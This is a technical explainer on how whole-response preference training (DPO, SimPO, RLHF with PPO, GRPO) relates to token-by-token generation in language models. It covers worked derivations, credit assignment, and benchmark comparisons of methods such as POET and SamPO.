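# Whole-response preference training and token-by-token generation in language models

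## How models write token by token and are trained on whole responses

A large language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. A chat assistant writes an answer by repeating that prediction until it produces a special token that marks the end. Developers first train the model on very large collections of text and then adjust it so that its answers suit people better. Much of this adjustment is preference training, in which a person or another model reads two complete responses and picks the better one. Some researchers regard it as a defect in the training methods that they rely on judgements of whole responses when the model writes one token at a time.

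### Generating a response

Write x for the prompt and y for a response made of tokens y_1, y_2 and so on up to y_T. At each step the model's prediction depends on the prefix, meaning the prompt together with the part of the response written so far. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = ∏ π(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here π is the policy, the model viewed as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability, and y_<t is the response tokens before position t. This factorisation is the chain rule of probability, so it holds exactly. Training code uses its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Because the token probabilities multiply, whole responses are extremely improbable. For example, a response of 300 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion.

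The network's last layer produces one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a | prefix) = exp(l_a / τ) / Σ_b exp(l_b / τ)

where l_a is the logit of token a, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting that the developer or user picks at generation time. Suppose three candidate tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5 the leading token rises to 0.87, and at temperature 2 it falls to 0.51.

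Sampling draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and sampling approaches this behavior as the temperature goes to zero. Either way, the new token joins the prefix, every later prediction depends on it, and ordinary decoding never revises it. Greedy decoding can therefore miss the most probable response. For example, if token A has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.5, the resulting response has probability 0.30. If token B has probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9, that response has probability 0.36, but greedy decoding misses it because it picks A first.

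### From pairs of responses to a reward

Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune the model on example answers. The loss at this stage measures how well the model predicts each token of an example from the example's own preceding tokens. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the update as a sum over tokens, each with a coefficient of 1. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (revised through November 2026), contrasts this with preference training, which works on whole responses and can also show the model what to avoid.

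Preference training uses pairs of complete responses to the same prompt, with one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". In the classic procedure, the fine-tuned model writes both responses and a human labeller compares them. Labellers often use a scale of five or eight steps, but training usually uses only which response they preferred. Today a model often does the judging. For instance, in *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) sampled five responses per prompt at temperature 0.8, scored them with a small ranking model, and kept the best and the worst as a pair. Other datasets use responses that the model being trained did not write. Lambert reports that for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen responses came from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion.

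To turn such choices into a score, most methods use a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of the chosen response y_c beating the rejected response y_r depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y_c beats y_r | x) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

σ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so it is impossible to tell from comparisons whether both responses were good or both were bad.

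In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to the pairs by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)). The reward model is typically a language model with an extra output that gives one number, usually computed from its internal state at the last token of the response. They then train the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward of responses sampled from the policy. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's distribution moves away from that of a frozen reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from which training began. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a constraint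 the policy may converge on a single high-reward answer. The KL term is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own responses, so it too can be written as a sum over tokens.

### A reward that arrives at the last token

Reinforcement learning algorithms expect a reward after each action. If each token is an action, RLHF has only one reward to give, and it gives it at the end:

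r_t = r(x, y) if t = T, and r_t = 0 if t < T

Implementations normally do not discount later rewards, so the total reward that follows any token is r(x, y). If the code applies the KL penalty token by token, the total also includes those penalties. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out that developers fit the reward model as if the whole response were a single action, yet the reinforcement learning that follows treats every token as an action.

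How the final reward reaches the earlier tokens depends on the algorithm. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard choice in early RLHF, trains a second network to predict, from each prefix, the reward still to come. Each token's update is multiplied by its advantage, which reflects how the outcome compares with that prediction and can differ between tokens. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops the second network. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token of that response. If two responses have rewards of 3 and 1, every token of the first gets +1 and every token of the second gets −1, even the tokens of a good sentence in the second response.

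Post-training has gained many more stages since OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for RLHF in 2022, but it still uses a training signal based on whole responses. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 learned largely from rewards that a program computes by checking the final answer, and GRPO applies that reward across a chain of reasoning that may be tens of thousands of tokens long. Several 2026 models, including DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, add a distillation stage that merges separately trained specialists into one model, but according to Lambert, the specialists still go through extensive reinforcement learning.

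### DPO and SimPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs directly. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the contrast simply: RLHF uses the preference data to train a reward model, which then trains the policy, and DPO leaves out the intermediate model. The derivation is short. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective is

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

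where Z(x) adds up the numerator over all possible responses so that the probabilities sum to 1. The reason is that the objective can be rewritten as −β times the KL divergence between π and this distribution, plus a term that does not involve π, and a KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions are the same. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

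Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because the sum covers every possible text. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. Putting the trainable policy π in the place of π_opt leaves a loss that needs nothing but the probabilities of two given responses:

L_DPO = −E log σ( β log [π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] )

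Each of the two terms inside σ is an implicit reward, and their difference is the margin. Now write s_t for the log-ratio of a single token, log [π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]. Because log-probabilities add up, the same loss becomes

L_DPO = −E log σ( β Σ s_t over the chosen response − β Σ s_t over the rejected response )

The logistic function acts once, on the difference between the two totals. No term in the loss concerns any particular token.

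The gradient makes the consequence clearer. For each pair DPO computes one weight, w = σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen), which is close to 1 when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and close to 0 once the margin is wide. The update raises the log-probability of every chosen token with coefficient βw and lowers that of every rejected token with the same coefficient. Lambert writes that tokens still receive different gradients according to their contribution to the margin, which lets the optimiser find the ones that matter. The gradients do differ. A token that the model already predicts with near certainty barely moves, and if both responses open with the same words, the updates for those words cancel exactly. But these differences come from the model's existing probabilities and from the overlap between the two texts. The label supplies one bit per pair. (In their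 2024 paper Rafailov and colleagues do prove that DPO has a consistent token-level reading.)

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) starts from a more specific complaint. A model generates text from π alone, with no reference model present, whereas DPO's score compares π with π_ref. Meng and colleagues therefore replace the implicit reward with the average log-probability per token:

r_SimPO(x, y) = (β / |y|) log π(y | x) = (β / |y|) Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

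where |y| is the number of tokens. They divide by length because longer responses have lower total log-probability. With a plain sum, a chosen response longer than its rival could win only if training pushed its token probabilities up artificially. The SimPO loss also demands that the chosen response win by at least a target γ:

L_SimPO = −E log σ( r_SimPO(x, y_c) − r_SimPO(x, y_r) − γ )

Their main evidence for a discrepancy is that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) likewise states that SimPO's reward ranking agrees with the likelihood ranking at generation, while DPO's often does not.

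That finding is weaker evidence of a fault than it seems. The KL-penalised objective rewards raising the chosen response's probability relative to the reference model, even if that response remains less probable than the rejected one. Suppose two responses have equal length and the reference model gives the chosen one a log-probability 30 units lower than the rejected one. With a reward gap of 2 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy narrows the difference by 2 / 0.1 = 20 units, so the chosen response is still 10 units lower even though the policy is optimal. Sampling also draws one token at a time and never computes a response's average log-probability.

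The benchmark results mostly favour SimPO. On AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model compares answers to 805 questions with a baseline's, one of the models based on Mistral 7B won 21.5% of comparisons after SimPO and 15.1% after DPO, with a correction for length. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained new models with both methods as baselines. With Llama 3 8B as the base model, SimPO led on AlpacaEval 2 by 28.0% to 16.9% but trailed on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, by 13.5% to 18.6%. SimPO also removes the reference model, averages over length and adds a target margin all at once. Meng and colleagues found that their method produced longer and worse text without the averaging, so some of the gain may come from controlling length and have little to do with how models decode.

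Lambert lists more than a dozen variants of the two methods and judges the choice among them far less important than the data and the initial model. He reports that DPO performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons, but still recommends that most practitioners start with DPO because it is so much simpler to run.

### What the mismatch could mean

Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "reward-generation gap" for a discrepancy between the training objectives of methods like DPO and SimPO and the way models decode. They use it to cover equal weight for every token, margins that grow while the reward of the chosen response falls, and early errors that build up during generation. These problems have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another, so it is better to consider the possible mismatches separately.

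A 300-token response involves 300 choices, most of them harmless and perhaps a few decisive, but it may get only one label, which doesn't distinguish between them. This problem, called credit assignment, affects GRPO as much as DPO, and PPO uses a second network to try to solve it.

DPO teaches a model which continuation is better after the earlier words of a stored response, which the model may not have written. When the model generates text, it continues from its own words, and these may form prefixes that are not in the dataset. This concern is known as exposure bias. Training on the model's own samples would help, but more detailed labels would not.

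The DPO loss for a pair of responses depends only on the margin between their log-ratios, which compare each response's probability under the trained model with its probability under the reference model. The loss is the same whether the chosen and rejected responses have log-ratios of +10 and −10 or −5 and −25, although in the second case both have become less probable than they were before training. The lost probability must go to other texts, and the pair contains no information about which. Lambert describes this joint fall as common in DPO training and adds that its practical effect is not well known.

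A different mismatch arises when the preference signal is fixed before the model starts writing. Some techniques read a preference from the model's internal activations at the last tokens of the prompt, or change those activations by adding a steering vector only there. Researchers would have to measure whether the change still influences the response several hundred tokens later, and this has little to do with how any training loss treats whole responses.

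The main training methods are exposed to these problems in different combinations:

| Method | Who writes the training responses | How the judgement reaches the tokens | What the update depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | A stored dataset, often from other models | One coefficient for all tokens of a response | The margin between two implicit rewards |
| SimPO | A stored dataset, often from other models | One coefficient, divided by the response's length | The margin between two average log-probabilities |
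| RLHF with PPO | The policy itself | A reward at the last token, which a second network helps to spread | The reward compared with a prediction from each prefix |
| GRPO | The policy itself, several responses per prompt | One advantage, copied to every token | The reward compared with the rest of the group |

Critics blame the mismatch for several kinds of bad output, two of which are easy to confuse because both are called "collapse". Generation collapse is visible in a single sample, where the text degenerates, for example into one token repeated without end. Diversity loss is visible only when someone compares many samples for the same prompt, because each reads well but their content is nearly the same. A model can have either problem without the other. In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving variety, and they report degenerate text when they removed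 the weight w from the gradient. Greedy decoding returns the same response every time however varied the model's distribution is, and a low temperature comes close to doing so, which means identical outputs are evidence of diversity loss only if the decoding settings allowed different ones.

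## When a whole-response objective fixes every token choice

In principle, judgements of complete responses can determine the probability of every token in them. The proof applies to DPO as well as to reinforcement learning, and it requires no labels on individual tokens. But it describes an ideal optimum, which real training falls short of in several ways.

### A two-token example

Suppose every response has two tokens, first A or B, then C or D. The reference model picks each token with equal probability, so the responses AC, AD, BC and BD each have probability 0.25. Their rewards r are 2, 0, 1 and 1, and β is 1. Under the KL-penalised objective, the optimal probability of a response is proportional to its reference probability times exp(r / β). The exponentials are 7.39, 1, 2.72 and 2.72. Because the reference probabilities are equal, dividing each exponential by their total of 13.83 gives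 the optimal probabilities, which are 0.534, 0.072, 0.197 and 0.197.

A model that writes one token at a time can match these numbers in only one way. It must start with A with probability 0.607, the optimal policy's combined probability of AC and AD (added before rounding). After A it must choose C with probability 0.88, and after B it must choose C and D equally often.

If the reference model wrote the second token, A and B would both earn an average reward of 1. A is the better start only because the trained policy will usually follow it with C. Scoring first tokens by the reference model's continuations would rate A and B equally, and training on those scores would miss the optimum. How strongly the optimal policy favors A depends on β. At β = 10, it starts with A only 50.1% of the time, because the penalty keeps its choice of second token close to the reference model's random choice.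 At β = 0.1, it starts with A more than 99.9% of the time.

Comparisons between whole responses are enough to recover this policy, without labellers judging whether A is a good first token. Under the Bradley–Terry model, AC beats AD in 88% of comparisons and BC in 73%, while BC and BD each win half of theirs. With unlimited labels for those three pairs, the DPO loss is lowest when the margins are 2, 1 and 0. These three margins, plus the rule that probabilities sum to 1, determine the probabilities of all four responses.

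### Prefixes, tokens and future value

Reinforcement learning describes a problem by its states, the actions available in each, and the rewards that follow. For text, the state is the prefix and the action is the next token, which is then added to the prefix. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) already described language models this way. Rafailov and colleagues used this token-level decision process in *From r to Q* to derive DPO a second time.

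Write h_t for the prefix before token t, and r(h_t, y_t) for the reward for adding y_t. This reward may be zero until the last token. The derivation depends on the soft Bellman equation, which links the reward at one step to the value of what comes later. With the reference model written out, it is

V(h_t) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a | h_t) exp( [r(h_t, a) + V(h_t + a)] / β )

where the sum runs over the vocabulary, h_t + a is the prefix with token a added, and V is zero once the response has ended. V(h_t) is the future reward expected from the prefix if the optimal policy writes the rest, minus the KL penalty it pays on the way. The equation is "soft" because the result lies between the average over the reference model's choices and the maximum over all choices. A small β moves it towards the maximum.

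In the example, V is 1.434 after A and 1 after B. The value after A is the optimal policy's average reward of 1.762 minus a penalty of 0.328 for choosing C much more often than the reference model does. Applying the equation again gives a value of 1.240 for the prompt.

The optimal policy reweights the reference model's choices by reward and future value:

π(y_t | h_t) = π_ref(y_t | h_t) exp( [r(h_t, y_t) + V(h_{t+1}) − V(h_t)] / β )

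For A this gives 0.5 × exp(0 + 1.434 − 1.240) = 0.607, the same figure as before. This time the calculation uses the token and what can follow it, without listing the probabilities of whole responses.

Rafailov and colleagues write Q for the sum r(h_t, y_t) + β log π_ref(y_t | h_t) + V(h_{t+1}). The optimal policy is then a softmax over Q / β, which has the same form as a language model's softmax over logits. Any language model is therefore the optimal policy for some token-level reward, though perhaps a very strange one. They prove that rewards and Q functions correspond one-to-one by working backwards from the ends of responses. The proof relies on a growing text never returning to an earlier prefix.

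To get from here to the DPO loss, take the logarithm of the policy equation and write s_t, as before, for the log-ratio of a token's probabilities under the policy and the reference model:

β s_t = r(h_t, y_t) + V(h_{t+1}) − V(h_t)

Now add this up over a response. The value of every intermediate prefix appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel:

β Σ s_t = Σ r(h_t, y_t) − V(x)

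Only the value of the prompt remains. It is the same for the chosen and the rejected response, so it disappears when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one total from the other. The result is the DPO loss, with each implicit reward written as a sum of per-token terms. (V(x) is the quantity β log Z(x) from the original derivation.)

The optimum of the two-token example looks like this:

| Response | Reward | Optimal probability | Log-ratio of first token | Log-ratio of second token | Total |
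|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 2 | 0.534 | 0.194 | 0.566 | 0.760 |
| AD | 0 | 0.072 | 0.194 | −1.434 | −1.240 |
| BC | 1 | 0.197 | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 |
| BD | 1 | 0.197 | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 |

Every total is 1.240 below the reward, as the equation requires. The log-ratios of single tokens differ widely, even though DPO's gradient applies one coefficient to all the tokens of a response. They differ because training uses several pairs. AC and AD share their first token, so comparing them moves only the probabilities of C and D after A. Comparing AC with BC also changes how often the policy starts with A. Together the labels allow only one solution, although neither label singles out a token.

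### Many token rewards, one policy

You can't tell from whole-response labels how a labeller would have divided the reward among the tokens. In the example, a scorer might give all the reward at the second token. Or it might give 1.5 for A and 1 for B at the first token, then add 0.5 for C or subtract 1.5 for D after A, and add nothing after B. The totals are 2, 0, 1 and 1 either way, so the comparisons and the optimal policy are the same.

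The general rule is called reward shaping. Two token-level rewards are equivalent if some function Φ of the prefix, equal to zero at the end of every response, satisfies

r′(h_t, y_t) = r(h_t, y_t) + Φ(h_{t+1}) − Φ(h_t)

Over a whole response, the added terms cancel, as the values did, except for −Φ(x), which is the same for every response to the prompt. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that such a change does not affect the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues add that it does not affect the preference probabilities either, and that every token-level reward has an equivalent of the form β s_t. DPO therefore loses no generality by using log-ratios as its rewards.

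At the optimum, a token's log-ratio s_t multiplied by β is its advantage, meaning how much the token improves or worsens the prospects of the response. A has a positive log-ratio even if its own reward is zero, because it makes a good ending available. D after A has a strongly negative one because it rules out that ending, while D after B does not worsen the response's prospects. The optimal policy does not require a separate judgement on every token, but such judgements could still make learning faster or more reliable, which is a reason to consider token-level losses.

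### Whole-response scores as next-token scores

In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) derive the same recursion from the chain rule of probability. An energy-based model gives each complete response a single score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective is such a model, with the score r / β + log π_ref. Tan and Hong (2025) point out in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that this follows from the objective, whether training uses PPO, GRPO or DPO.

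Blondel and colleagues prove that every set of whole-response scores corresponds to a set of next-token scores that gives each response the same probability. Converting next-token scores into a score for a given response takes work proportional to the response's length times the vocabulary size. Converting whole-response scores into next-token scores is much harder because it requires summing over all possible continuations. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of 300 tokens, there are about 10^1500 of them.

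No training method carries out that sum. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes an ordinary language model as a sampler that replaces these intractable calculations with learned ones. The network has to produce a number from the prefix alone that reflects how well the rest of the response could go. Blondel and colleagues consider this a burden, since a model that scores finished responses has access to the whole text at once.

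Experiments tested the theory on tiny synthetic language models, for which a computer can do the full sum. One network used only the preceding tokens, while the other scored whole sequences. Trained on the same examples, both reached the same minimum loss, and their loss curves stayed close throughout. The experiments involved predicting example text rather than learning from preferences. Nobody can repeat the exact check at the scale of a chat assistant.

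For larger models, they bound the KL divergence between the model and the ideal policy at 2Tε, where T is the maximum response length in tokens and ε is the largest error in any next-token score. With 300 tokens and an error of 0.01, the bound is 6, which would allow the two to write very different text. Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 would require every score to be accurate to about 0.00017. Actual divergence may be much smaller than this worst case, but the guarantee weakens as responses get longer.

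Blondel and colleagues use these results to answer Bachmann and Nagarajan's 2024 criticism that next-token training is short-sighted. They attribute planning failures to the difficulty of reaching the optimum, because the ideal next-token scores already include the value of what follows. This defends the objective but doesn't show that a trained model gets close to the optimum.

### Signs of credit assignment in a trained model

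Rafailov and colleagues looked for token-level credit in Pythia 2.8B after training it with DPO on whole summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant had named a salary range of $38,000 to $45,000, received an offer of $38,000 for an entry-level position, and asked whether to negotiate. The researchers took a correct summary of the post and made a second version with two errors, an offer of $250,000 and a "management position". They then coloured each token by its implicit reward.

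The wrong salary and the wrong position stood out with low scores, while most other tokens kept similar scores. The model also scored the words between the two errors normally, so the first mistake did not lower the score of everything after it. Other examples include a summary with an invented "busted knee" and another that wrongly mentions an iPhone.

This is evidence that a whole-response label can teach a model something about particular tokens, but it comes from a handful of examples with planted factual errors, which are easy to locate. The researchers call the evidence qualitative and ask for larger studies. They didn't measure how often the scores pick out the right tokens, or test mistakes such as a poor opening that spoils an otherwise sound answer. Recognising an error in a finished summary is also different from avoiding it while writing one.

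Their second experiment did involve generation. If a policy's probabilities already include future value, a more probable response has a higher combination of reward and reference log-probability. The team searched for more probable responses with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step instead of one. They had GPT-4 compare the results with the preferred human summaries for 256 test posts. Using five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15% for models trained with three values of β.

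With more than five beams, the summaries became far longer and the win rate fell. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as over-optimisation, in which a stronger search finds responses that the learned reward overrates. The gain at five beams suggests that the model's probabilities contain useful information about quality, but the later decline suggests that they are misleading for some responses a wider search reaches. The gain does not prove the theory, since beam search can also help models that never had preference training.

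### What the equivalence assumes

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) states that RLHF and DPO both recover the optimal policy given infinite preference data, exact optimisation, and sufficiently expressive reward and policy models. They may reach it by different paths and at different speeds. In practice, each of these conditions is doubtful, as is the assumption that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.

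Under the preference model, the weaker response must sometimes win, at a rate that depends on the reward gap. But many datasets contain only one label per pair, and some labels come from a fixed ranking. In the SimPO experiments, for instance, the response that the ranking model scored higher always won. If AC beats AD every time, the DPO loss has no minimum at any finite margin. It is 0.127 at a margin of 2, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, and it keeps falling as the probability of D after A approaches zero. The penalty strength β then no longer keeps the policy near the reference model, and the result depends on when training stops. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Fisch and others in which this kind of overfitting often gave even preferred responses a probability near zero.

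Suppose the labellers compare only AC with AD and BC with BD. Their labels settle only the second token, however many they provide. Both responses in a pair share the first token, so its probability cancels, and a policy that starts with A 1% of the time has the same loss as one that does so 60.7% of the time. To determine a policy, the comparisons for a prompt must link all the relevant responses, directly or through intermediate ones. Yang and colleagues state a similar requirement, that the comparisons form a connected graph, and expect datasets with reasonable coverage to meet it. But the graph contains only responses that someone compared. A dataset with one pair per prompt fixes one difference among an enormous number of possible responses, and the network must generalise from other prompts to fill in the rest. Off-policy data leaves a wider gap, because the trained model may seldom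 generate the prefixes it contains. Classic RLHF has the same problem, because its reward model must also score responses that no labeller compared.

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy has enough capacity for training to set each response's probability independently. In a real network, changing one response's probability also changes many others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of the resulting problem with three responses whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number θ, and the response probabilities are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Training starts from θ = 0, where all three responses are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Increasing θ makes the first response more likely but makes the second, which has the highest reward, less likely.

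Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. To match their reward gap of 1 at β = 1, DPO sets θ close to 1. The probabilities become about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the average reward falls to 1.85. Training has made the policy worse even with unlimited correct labels, perfect optimisation and a reference model that covers every response. If most comparisons were between the first two responses, DPO would move θ in the right direction. Reinforcement learning with the correct reward would too, because it optimises the average reward of the policy's own responses, regardless of which pairs were compared.

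It is harder to say how much this affects language models. A model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it cannot represent every reward exactly, but it may come close for the responses that matter. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives each training response an extra variable to account for the part of the reward that the policy can't represent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The improvement is large, but the extra variables also change how strongly each pair affects the model, so the experiment doesn't establish that limited capacity caused DPO's weaker result.

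Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives when the reference model favours the rejected response too strongly. This claim is too strong, because their own equations give both methods the same optimal policy. They are right that this policy can still prefer the rejected response, as in the earlier example of a chosen response that starts 30 log-probability units behind with β = 0.1. People who find that unacceptable want a different objective, and Yang and colleagues offer one that adds a constraint in favour of the chosen response. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, it scored 26.6% against DPO's 25.1% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, and 32.6% against 28.9% on Arena-Hard.

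Their argument about how training slows down is stronger. DPO's weight on the pair in that example starts at 0.5 and would fall to about 0.05 by the time the two responses were equally probable. A run that ends after a fixed number of steps may therefore stop far from the minimum of its loss, and the equivalence applies only at the minimum.

**Decoding.** Even a perfectly trained policy produces the optimal distribution only if the user samples at temperature 1. In the two-token example, sampling at temperature 0.5 raises the probability of starting with A from 0.607 to 0.704. Sharpening the distribution over whole responses by the same amount would raise it to 0.790, which is also the optimum for β = 0.5. The two probabilities differ because lowering the temperature at the first token doesn't factor in how the same change will improve the token after A.

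## Why early tokens matter more than the loss assumes

A model that opens an answer badly often fails to recover, because every later token builds on the opening. Xiao and colleagues argue that DPO and SimPO don't account for this because their losses weight all tokens equally, and they present this as one cause of the reward-generation gap. Training that reached the ideal optimum would need no extra weight on the opening, but real training stops short of it, so the choice of which tokens to emphasise could still matter.

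### Uncertain openings

Xiao and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty at each position in its responses to UltraFeedback prompts. Uncertainty was highest at the start and fell as the text grew. The first 20 tokens of a 300-token response account for only 7% of the terms in the DPO sum, so later tokens can dominate the margin. Training may therefore give a pair a wide margin while hardly making the better opening more likely.

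DPO weights all tokens equally, but its updates are larger for less probable tokens. The gradient on a token's own logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so a token with probability 0.1 gets nine times the gradient of one with probability 0.9. Uncertain tokens are more common near the start, so DPO already makes larger updates there, and the objection to equal weighting has to be that they are not large enough.

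### Prefix quality

To find out how early two responses diverge, Xiao and colleagues define the quality of a prefix as the average reward of the complete responses that could follow it:

Q(y_≤k) = E[ r(x, y_≤k + rest) ], with the rest sampled from a policy

Here y_≤k is the first k tokens of the response. The experiment used stand-ins for a perfect policy and reward, so Q differs from the value V in the derivation of DPO. For V, the optimal policy generates the rest of the response and is subject to a KL penalty.

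In one experiment, both responses in 1,000 pairs from UltraFeedback were cut at various positions. Two models, Zephyr (a chat model based on Mistral 7B) and a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, each completed the prefixes several times, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored the results. The gap in quality between chosen and rejected prefixes appeared early, grew as the prefixes got longer, and then levelled off.

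The gap has to grow from zero at the prompt to the full difference between the two responses, so the informative part is how soon it gets there. An early plateau means that later tokens add little to the difference on average across the 1,000 pairs, though some pairs could still be decided near the end.

### POET and the missing future value

Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training (POET) addresses this problem by cutting both responses to the length of the shorter one. If the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one 250, training uses the first 250 tokens of each. The loss stays the same, and there is no new setting to tune. Because the cut falls at a different length in each pair, training compares prefixes of many lengths.

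A theorem supports the idea. Score a prefix by the reward it has earned so far plus the value of what can follow:

G_k(y) = Σ_{t≤k} r(h_t, y_t) + V(h_{k+1})

Suppose labellers compared prefixes of equal length according to the Bradley–Terry model, using these scores. Summing the per-token equation for DPO up to position k gives

β Σ_{t≤k} s_t = G_k(y) − V(x)

V(x) is the same for both prefixes, so it cancels, as it did for whole responses. Comparing prefixes therefore leads to the same optimal policy as comparing complete responses.

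POET cannot use these scores, because nobody can compute V and the datasets contain labels only for complete responses. Instead, it gives the shortened pair the label of the full pair. That label also reflects the removed tokens, which contribute β Σ_{t>k} s_t at the optimum, so reusing it is exact only if this sum is zero.

In the two-token example, whole-response labels can mislead if they are reused for the first token alone. AD loses to BC 73% of the time, so the labels for that pair would favour B, even though the optimal policy starts with A 60.7% of the time. AC beats BC 73% of the time, so the labels for that pair would favour A. If the reference model wrote the responses, both kinds of pair would be equally common, so the labels would average out to 50% and the model would learn nothing from them about its first token.

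Xiao and colleagues argue that the plateau makes the difference in future value negligible for long prefixes. That depends on how the reward is divided among the tokens. If the whole reward arrives at the last token, the future value V after a long prefix still includes almost all of it, and the plateau shows only that the difference has stopped growing. The plateau does support the weaker claim that the removed tokens seldom change which response ranks higher.

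They also tested this claim directly, by completing the shortened response and comparing it with the one that POET leaves whole. The original ranking held in 98.5% of cases for a dataset of Llama 3 8B Instruct's own responses. It held in 93.8% for an earlier version of that dataset, labelled by a weaker reward model, and in 91.4% for UltraFeedback, where Zephyr continued text from other models. The highest figure is partly circular, because ArmoRM both labelled those pairs and judged the completions.

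### How much of the gain is length control

The table compares standard training with POET. DeepSeek-V3 was the judge for AlpacaEval 2, which has a raw win rate and a length-controlled one that corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Model and loss | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | Change in average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base, DPO | 12.9 → 24.7 | 10.6 → 17.7 | 11.2 → 14.6 | −11% |
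| Llama 3 Base, DPO | 16.9 → 28.4 | 14.4 → 21.4 | 18.6 → 25.5 | −15% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, DPO | 65.9 → 70.4 | 63.3 → 58.2 | 36.3 → 29.1 | −19% |
| Gemma 2 Instruct, DPO | 78.4 → 79.7 | 76.1 → 72.2 | 61.2 → 61.7 | −13% |
| Mistral Base, SimPO | 20.0 → 24.2 | 18.0 → 23.7 | 16.0 → 17.4 | +9% |
| Llama 3 Base, SimPO | 28.0 → 33.8 | 25.3 → 32.3 | 13.5 → 14.8 | +11% |

With DPO, all four models wrote shorter answers after POET, so length control is an obvious alternative explanation for the gains. DPO's score has one term per token, so longer responses get larger sums, as *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) explains. In the earlier pair of 400 and 250 tokens, if the policy raised every token's log-ratio by 0.05 regardless of content, the difference between the totals would grow by 7.5. After POET, both responses have 250 terms, so the effect cancels.

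An earlier method, SamPO, makes it possible to separate the two explanations. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) proposed it purely to correct DPO's length bias. SamPO computes the score from the same number of tokens from each response, but picks them at random instead of taking the first ones. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison on Mistral Base, it raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 12.9% to 22.4%, about 80% of POET's gain, without emphasizing early tokens.

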